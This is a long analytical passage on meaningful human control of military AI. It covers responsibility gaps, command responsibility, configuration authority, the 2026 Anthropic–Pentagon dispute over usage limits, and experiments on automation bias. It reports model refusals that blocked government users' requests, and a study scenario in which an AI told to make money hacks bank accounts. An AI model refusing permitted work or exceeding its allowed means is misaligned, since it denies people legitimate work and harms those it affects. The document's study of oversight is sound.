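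In September 2025, 42 states backed the phrase "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 had brought the phrase into use in 2013. "Control" implies that a person can affect what happens, and "meaningful" is meant to exclude a person who merely presses a button. Supporters usually take the phrase to require that the user can foresee what the weapon will attack, and that attacks are limited in area and duration. Just Security describes the phrase as no less ambiguous than the American one. That criticism has some merit because no treaty defines the phrase, but its supporters do agree that a person's presence is not enough.

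The differences are easier to see with a weapon such as the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radar emitters by itself. Suppose a commander sends one to search 400 square kilometres for two hours. Under the US phrase, the commander's assessment before launch could be enough. Under the British one, choosing the area and the time limit could count as involvement, provided someone had documented it. NATO's principle would require an officer who is clearly responsible for the launch. Meaningful human control would probably require a smaller area or a shorter flight, unless the commander had good reason to think that every radar in the area was a lawful target.

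The order of strictness changes for a system like Lavender, which recommends people as targets but does not fire weapons. The US directive covers only weapons, so its phrase does not apply, and the talks on meaningful human control are also about weapons. NATO's principles cover military AI in general, and JSP 936 expressly includes decision-support tools. The most demanding phrase therefore has little effect on the kind of system armies now use to choose many targets.

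### Tracking and tracing

The main philosophical account of meaningful human control comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to a whole system of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

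The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One such reason is that the commander does not want to hit a hospital. A weapon that homes in on any radar signal fails to track that reason if someone has put a radar on a hospital roof. The commander can restore tracking by giving the weapon better sensors, or by sending it only where there are no hospitals.

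The second condition, tracing, requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them to account for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A defensive gun on a ship in an empty sea might meet both conditions with nobody at the controls. They may both fail when an analyst spends 20 seconds on each name from a model she does not understand. Being able to tell these cases apart is the account's major advantage over the term "in the loop", which describes only a person's place in the process.

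The account is harder to turn into a rule because it gives no scale for how well a system must track reasons, and the people involved may have conflicting ones. Tracing can also fail in a large project even when everyone is competent, because only the engineers understand the model and only the commander understands the battle. A rule can partly fix this by requiring that the person with authority to approve an attack receive enough training and test results to understand how the system fails, and by barring anyone without them from that role.

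### The responsibility gap

Tracing addresses an older worry that no one may be responsible for the outcome. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. He began from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what was happening and had enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning in use comes to follow rules that nobody wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. He argued that when such a machine causes harm, no one meets the conditions for blame, although our practices assume that someone must.

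In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and argued that no one can be responsible for the deaths these weapons cause. The programmer may have warned the buyer that the weapon could choose wrong targets, the commander's orders do not determine what it chooses, and the machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but are not fully responsible, and concluded that using them would be unethical.

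One reply to the gap argument is that someone can know a risk without being able to predict the outcome. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park cannot predict whom it will bite but is still to blame. Likewise, a commander who uses an unpredictable weapon near civilians has made a reckless choice of their own. This seems right, but it doesn't cover a commander who takes a reasonable risk with a well-tested weapon and is unlucky. Perhaps nobody is to blame in that case, as with some artillery accidents. Sparrow rejected the comparison with artillery because a shell that lands in the wrong place has not chosen to go there.

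Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed instead that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would identify someone to hold responsible, but it is less clear whether that person would deserve the blame, since an officer whose career depends on accepting would hardly be doing so voluntarily.

Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several responsibility gaps, which concern culpability, the duty to explain oneself to others, the duty of public bodies to account to citizens, and the duty to prevent future harm. This is probably the most useful reply for people who write rules, because each gap has a different remedy. For example, an inquiry can establish in public why a strike killed the wrong people even if no one is guilty of anything.

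Sparrow's argument is about autonomous weapons. With decision support, a person has approved the strike, so there is always someone who can be identified as having made the decision. But Matthias's condition about knowledge still matters. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the concern that human-AI teams can spread agency in ways that obscure who is responsible. The 2022 British policy likewise identifies the responsibility gap as a risk for systems that make recommendations as well as those that make decisions.

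### How far command responsibility reaches

The existing legal doctrine of command responsibility can make leaders responsible for crimes they did not commit themselves. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, set out the doctrine. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent and, where necessary, suppress and report breaches of the law of war by people under their control. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of responsibility if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and they failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or stop it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but command responsibility is also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

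The doctrine fits AI badly in one important respect. Both articles are about people, and a model is not a subordinate. It cannot intend anything or commit a war crime, so the commander has no breach by the model to answer for. Just Security raises a separate difficulty about the drone swarm, whose search for scattered tanks arguably breaks the chain of human judgment behind the original target.

When a commander personally approves a model's recommendation, the approval is the commander's own act, and the law judges it by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. That information includes the model's output, such as a score of 0.94, and known problems, such as a report from the previous week that the system had been mistaking ambulances for supply trucks. A commander who made the feasible checks and was honestly mistaken has probably committed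 no crime. Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it, whereas the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

Command responsibility matters more for the superior one level up. A general's officers might approve 300 recommendations a shift. If she receives reports that they are approving attacks on people they have no reason to think are fighters, she has the information that Article 86 describes. She must then act, for example by slowing the pace, replacing the officers or suspending the system. She cannot defend herself by pointing out that a human approved each strike.

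The doctrine still leaves a gap because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Early in the Iran war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school. According to NOTUS, they had labelled it a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If every officer in the chain honestly believed the label, a prosecutor would struggle to find the underlying crime, however careless the organisation had been. The press has reported that people ignored warnings, which would matter a great deal if the warnings had reached a superior. The state can owe compensation either way, but criminal law is poorly suited to harm that results from many small, honest failures. Before such a failure occurs, a rule on authority has to give someone the duty of keeping the target list current.

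### The moral crumple zone

When nobody clearly had control, people often blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this person and used it to analyse several accidents in work published in 2019.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing readings, and they stalled the aircraft. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older disasters, quotes her explanation that the pilots were blamed because the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, which left the pilot as the only possible malfunction.

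The same work puts the 2018 Uber crash in this category. A self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at her phone and was partly to blame, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to guard against the complacency that sets in when a person watches a machine that usually works. The paper also gives a more ordinary example of a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot, and who is blamed for not catching a drug it should never have recommended.

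Experiments suggest the tendency is real but not universal. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people judged a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) appeared to find the opposite. Its 50 participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, after which the AI hacked bank accounts. They judged the AI more severely than the user and rated it as better able to foresee the outcome, at 68 against 38. The person's role may explain the difference. That user gave a harmless instruction and supervised nothing, whereas an officer or nurse overseeing an AI has a formal duty to catch its mistakes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reviews driving studies whose results also go both ways, depending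 on the comparison. A court cannot fine or imprison software, so if people blame the AI, either someone else is held liable or no one is.

The best existing safeguard is in the British policy of 2022, which tells the designated duty holder not to accept responsibility for a system unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. JSP 936 adds that a system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder". The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS assigned responsibility for lawful use more narrowly, to the human operator and the chain of command. That responsibility could extend to the generals who set the pace of work, or it could stop at the operator.

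A rule that avoids the crumple zone has to let the decider refuse a recommendation or suspend the system without having to prove the system wrong. It should also let the person decline the role. In an army the person cannot simply walk away, so a refusal should go up the escalation path, and a superior who overrules it should do so in writing and take over the responsibility. People who decide the workload, staffing and settings have to answer separately for those choices. The software must not quietly remove options that the rule provides. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied a support system that restricted how human overseers could intervene, and recommends designing oversight so that people keep the knowledge and causal influence that moral responsibility requires.

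### Who sets the thresholds

Organisations seem most likely to leave the power to configure the system unassigned. Suppose a targeting system recommends every building with a confidence score above 0.90, which produces 300 recommendations in a ten-hour shift. A technician lowers the threshold to 0.80, and the number rises to 750. The commander has the same authority on paper, but the average time for each recommendation falls from two minutes to 48 seconds, and the added recommendations are the ones with the lowest confidence scores.

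Something like this may have happened in Gaza. In Yuval Abraham's 2024 report for +972 Magazine and Local Call, an Israeli source said that the number of people Lavender marked kept changing, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broader, the source said, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. The Israeli military disputes the report and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the source is right, whoever changed the definition had more influence over who died than most of the officers who approved individual names.

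The problem grows with AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Someone has to write the agent's instructions, choose which tools and records it can use, and decide when it must stop and ask. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that office politics continues with agents, but the leverage shifts to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. He proposes auditing that power directly, though he has not yet tested his method. In one of his examples, a treasurer may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent for those above $500. If an administrator sets the limit in the payment software to $5,000, department heads lose their veto over most of the invoices they used to see, even though the written policy has not changed.

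Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who granted the legal authority or who is responsible for the result. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and held the company liable. Which person inside the company had authority over what the chatbot could promise was a separate question. Blycha and colleagues add two situations that a rule should cover: agents from the same organisation that work against each other, and an agent whose sub-agents keep acting after someone has withdrawn its authority. They propose their own architecture, a legal register of agents, and list its empirical validation as an open question.

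A setting in an AI system can even make a government decision unlawful. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* advises Australian agencies to build AI systems that respect the discretion legislation gives the decision-maker and ensure the decision-maker considers everything the law requires. A filter that hides late medical evidence from a benefits officer, who might never find out, would go against both parts of this advice.

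The office that holds the decision, or one above it, should therefore approve any change to what reaches a human or what the system may do alone. Engineers can propose and install the change, and a log should record the old setting, the new one and the approver. The rule has to list the settings that need this approval, because requiring a general's signature for every software patch would be impractical. The list should include thresholds, data sources, spending limits, permissions and new versions of the model. New versions need approval because an update from the supplier can change which buildings score above 0.90 even when the threshold stays the same.

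## Whether the AI supplier may set limits on use

A company that sells an AI model to an army can change the model's scores with an update, and it can also forbid some uses, either in the contract or by training the model to refuse. An officer can ignore a contract, but a trained refusal can block the use itself, possibly in the middle of an operation. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had a dispute over who should have the power to set such limits.

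### From "any lawful use" to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling of 27 August, gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on its use. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

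In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit appeals court explained that autonomous use could mean Claude identifying a target, determining that it met the criteria for attack and launching the strike. The prohibition would apparently still let Claude recommend a target to an officer who then decided, so it did not restrict most decision support.

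In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Under such a clause the supplier cannot restrict any use the law permits, and in practice government lawyers decide which uses are lawful unless someone takes the question to court.

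Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

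Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other vendors and that they would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate the company a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. As the court later noted, these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, while accepting that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

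### The government's measures and the court rulings

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

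The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) said that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department later gave the California court a similarly limited reading, saying that contractors could still use Claude for other work.

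Hegseth relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, designation under section 3252 | Exclusion under section 4713 |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
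| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by two judges to one |

In April the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against having judges manage military procurement during a war. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the two spring rulings together shut Anthropic out of deals with the Pentagon but not with the rest of government.

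The California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. The government had first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. It dropped that argument after Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The court also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

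In September the D.C. Circuit found ample support for the exclusion. It noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. The court rejected the free speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

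The evidence in the California case makes both incidents look less serious. The refusals the government stressed there happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, the national security version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation in a conversation with a software vendor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The Northern District of California also found that the two prohibitions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Still, a commander can't know from past performance what the next version will refuse to do.

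As of November 2026 the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under section 4713 stands, despite the company's victory in California. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling, and that Congress wrote the law with other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

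Neither court decided whether a supplier ought to limit military uses. The California ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another vendor, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling allows it to exclude a vendor that insists on limits. The consequences for other suppliers could still be large. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the September ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

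### The June memorandum

In June, while both cases were pending, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It addresses the chain of command and accountability for the use of AI, and it provides for ending contracts with companies that restrict that use. The memorandum also ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

Ending a contract is a much milder step than declaring a company a security risk. The California court expressly left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully, so this part of the memorandum does not depend on the government winning its appeals. This part makes clear that a supplier has no place in the chain of command, but removing the supplier's veto does not determine which officer may approve a strike.

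### The case for leaving it to the government

Voters in a democracy can remove the elected leaders who control the armed forces, but they can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to another company's limits, which could include a ban on strikes against a country where that company has valuable customers. If every supplier set its own limits, an army's options would depend on differing company policies that no legislature had approved.

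The government also makes a practical argument about reliability in wartime. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. But even a limit agreed in advance needs interpreting, and if a ship's defences must fire within 90 seconds, the crew has no time to call a company to ask whether this counts as autonomous warfare.

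Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He argues that the August ruling gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The remaining disagreement is over whether a company can take the government's business and keep its limits, which is a narrower dispute than the rhetoric of February suggested.

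Another argument concerns the technology's opacity. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If opacity is the problem, changing suppliers won't solve it, and the Pentagon has its own reason to keep such models from launching strikes unsupervised.

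### The case for letting suppliers set limits

Anthropic trained Claude and has probably seen more of its failures than any customer. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise. Likewise, an aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum load, and an air force would be unwise to exceed it.

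An air force can read an aircraft's manual and still decide to exceed the manufacturer's load limit in an emergency. An AI supplier's knowledge of its model is an excellent reason to make it disclose its test results, but a weaker reason to give it the final word on how the model is used. A limit imposed because a model performs poorly should also lapse once a better model passes the tests.

The lack of binding law is a stronger argument for supplier limits, particularly on surveillance. An "any lawful use" term protects people only as well as the law does. US agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A person could analyse only a little of it, but an AI system could combine it with other records to build profiles of millions of people. For autonomous weapons, the main US rule is a Pentagon directive, which the executive can rewrite without Congress.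 A supplier's contract may be one of the few limits that the executive can't change by itself.

A contractual limit is fragile, though. OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation. Contracts are also usually negotiated in private, and a company that needs the money can give up a limit. A statute would bind both the government and every supplier, and several bills in Congress now respond to the dispute.

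Until such a law exists, the most defensible arrangement is probably for suppliers to state their limits before signing a contract, and for the government to accept them or buy elsewhere. Suppliers should also disclose any refusals they have trained into a model, so that the military can test for them and commanders don't first discover them during an attack.

### Making models replaceable

Engineers could also reduce the supplier's power by changing how a military system uses the model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the state own everything around the model, including the software that assigns tasks, applies restrictions, keeps logs and controls approval. The model would become a replaceable part that only gives advice.

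An AI supplier can influence decisions without any formal authority. It can build restrictions into the model or its terms of use, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or withhold information that an auditor would need. Staff may also gradually adapt their habits to what the model will and won't do.

Suppose the brigade from the earlier example is looking for weapons stores. Under this design, the state's software labels each satellite image with its source and sends it to one or more models. The models return their findings in a common format, and the software checks those findings against the army's rules. A person reviews the result, and only an authorised officer can turn it into an order. If one supplier withdraws, the software sends the images to another supplier's model, and the commander's screen and powers stay the same.

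The Pentagon already had part of this with Claude Gov. Deployed versions did not change by themselves, the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version, and Anthropic could not see the prompts. Replacing Anthropic's products was still slow. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its own organisations 180 days to remove them.

Even with a common format, the army would have to test a replacement model and reset its thresholds, because the same score may no longer mean the same thing, as with a supplier's update. The state's software can block a model's answer but can't make the model give one, so if the best models all refuse a task, the army must use a worse model or do without. A contractor may also own the surrounding software, as Palantir does with the platform behind Maven, and the state would then depend on that company instead.

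Under Wei and Shu's design, a model's output must never directly trigger the use of force. This rule would prohibit the fully autonomous use that Anthropic refused to allow, so a state that adopted the design would be imposing one of the company's two limits on itself. The design would not impose the other limit, on mass surveillance, because a model can help to watch millions of people while only giving advice.

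Wei and Shu's proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiment. They want reviewers to be able to see which model, data and rules produced an output and to reject it, but the design can't ensure that reviewers have enough time to do so.

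## What a person needs in order to decide, and what experiments show

To decide whether to follow a machine's recommendation, a person needs enough time to consider it, information beyond the recommendation, the competence to judge it and the power to refuse it. Lacking any one of these can make the other three useless. A radiologist with 30 years' experience and full authority to overrule the software can do little if she has only five seconds per scan, and a trainee with an hour per scan may still not recognise a blood clot.

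The time a person needs depends on what they have to check. Comparing an aircraft's outline with a chart takes seconds, but working out whether a man who often phones fighters is a fighter himself could take days. The information has to include evidence that the person can examine independently, because someone who sees only a score of 0.94 can only agree or guess. It should also include how often the system is wrong in similar cases. Competence means knowing both the subject and the system. For example, an excellent doctor may not know that a particular tool performs badly on scans from an older machine.

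The power to refuse a recommendation depends on how difficult refusing is as well as on formal authority. If a benefits officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a page to reject it, the officer will probably accept it in most doubtful cases. Wei and Shu ask that staff be able to reject an output "without breaking workflow integrity", so that the rest of the process continues as normal. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose work Gaube and colleagues draw on, add that overseers must have suitable intentions. A reviewer whose bonus depends on speed could meet all four conditions and still not look for mistakes.

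### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses three of the four conditions. A company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, spot malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time, though a court might read it into "support".

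Most of Article 14 concerns what a system's design must allow people to do. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border work.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a test for the decision instead of the design. The test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", but the Act gives little detail on what that means. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts. European data protection authorities were more concrete in guidance they adopted in 2018, when the UK was still in the EU. They said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision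 and should consider all the relevant data, but they did not mention time either.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same officer. Suppose she spends eight seconds on each benefit refusal before confirming it. The software can comply with Article 14, because she could have overridden it. But under the British test her involvement is probably not meaningful, so the applicant gains the rights that come with a solely automated decision.

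Some newer laws address the power to refuse more directly. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* reports that Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, bans obstructing or disabling mechanisms for human control of AI. Malaysia has proposed a right to review by a person with the authority and competence to overrule the machine.

### When review reduces errors

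Even a reviewer who meets the legal tests can make the results worse. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the errors but also overrides 45 of the 900 correct recommendations. That leaves the 70 errors she missed and the 45 she introduced, so her review raises the error rate from 10% to 11.5%.

In general, let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Then:

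final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review helps if this is lower than e, the error rate without review. Multiplying out the first term gives e − ec, and cancelling e from both sides leaves:

ec > (1 − e)f

In other words, she must catch more errors than she introduces. In the example, ec is 3% and (1 − e)f is 4.5%. Equivalently, c/f must exceed (1 − e)/e, so her job gets harder as the system improves. At an error rate of 10%, she must catch errors at more than 9 times the rate at which she overrides correct outputs. At 1%, she must catch them at more than 99 times that rate.

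| System's error rate | Share of errors she must catch if she wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs | The same if she wrongly overrides 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | More than 12% | More than 2% |
| 10% | More than 45% | More than 9% |
| 5% | More than 95% | More than 19% |
| 1% | Impossible | More than 99% |

The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong output produces a right one. This is true for a yes-or-no question, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The formula also assumes that someone eventually learns the right answer, which may never happen after a strike on a building nobody can visit.

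Another assumption is that c and f stay the same when e changes, which probably makes reviewers look better than they are. Lyell and Coiera found in a 2016 review that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row is unlikely to check the next one as carefully as the first.

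The most important assumption is that all errors are equally bad. If the 1,000 recommendations are for strikes, the 30 errors that the reviewer catches might have killed civilians, while the 45 good targets she rejects may still be there tomorrow. Her review is worth having if a wrongful strike is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed target, and most people would put the ratio far higher. With incoming missiles, overriding a correct warning can be the worse error, since it could sink the ship. A rule that requires human review should therefore specify which kind of error the reviewer is meant to prevent.

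### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias lowers c, because people accept wrong outputs. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, raises f, because people reject correct ones. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of US Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three allied airmen. The crews' established practice was to defer to the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

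The largest experiment on a military task is by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

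People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Participants who got all five practice rounds right also switched less often after AI advice (18% of the time) than those who got none right (more than 25%).

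Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to advice. The study is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about how much harm deferring does.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

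This is encouraging, but the cadets took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, and the adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. None of them was tired or in danger during the test.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice, because it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the figure covered every easier round with AI advice.

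The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser was extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration, and in real life it often would be. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army that tells its officers a system is well tested should expect them to believe it, which makes the quality of the testing more important.

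### When people add accuracy

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things oversight might achieve. A person might take over when the system fails, catch individual errors, or work with the system so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Policymakers often seem to expect the third, but experiments have mostly not found it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23.

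The average hides a sharp division. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two tasks from a single study in the analysis illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |
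| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI's error rate was 27% in both the bird and hotel-review tasks, and participants received its advice in the same way. Human review cut the error rate to 10% for birds but raised it to 31% for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. If so, the value of review depends largely on the reviewer's competence at the task, and a person who was once a useful check may stop being one as the software improves.

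Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's output and showing how confident it was, made no significant difference on average. However, results varied a great deal between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers. The analysis also predates most research on large language models. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. They showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance, but the idea deserves far more testing.

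### Doctors and language models

Experience offers only some protection against bad advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, and no hospital would knowingly buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these results are weak evidence of how often such errors happen in practice.

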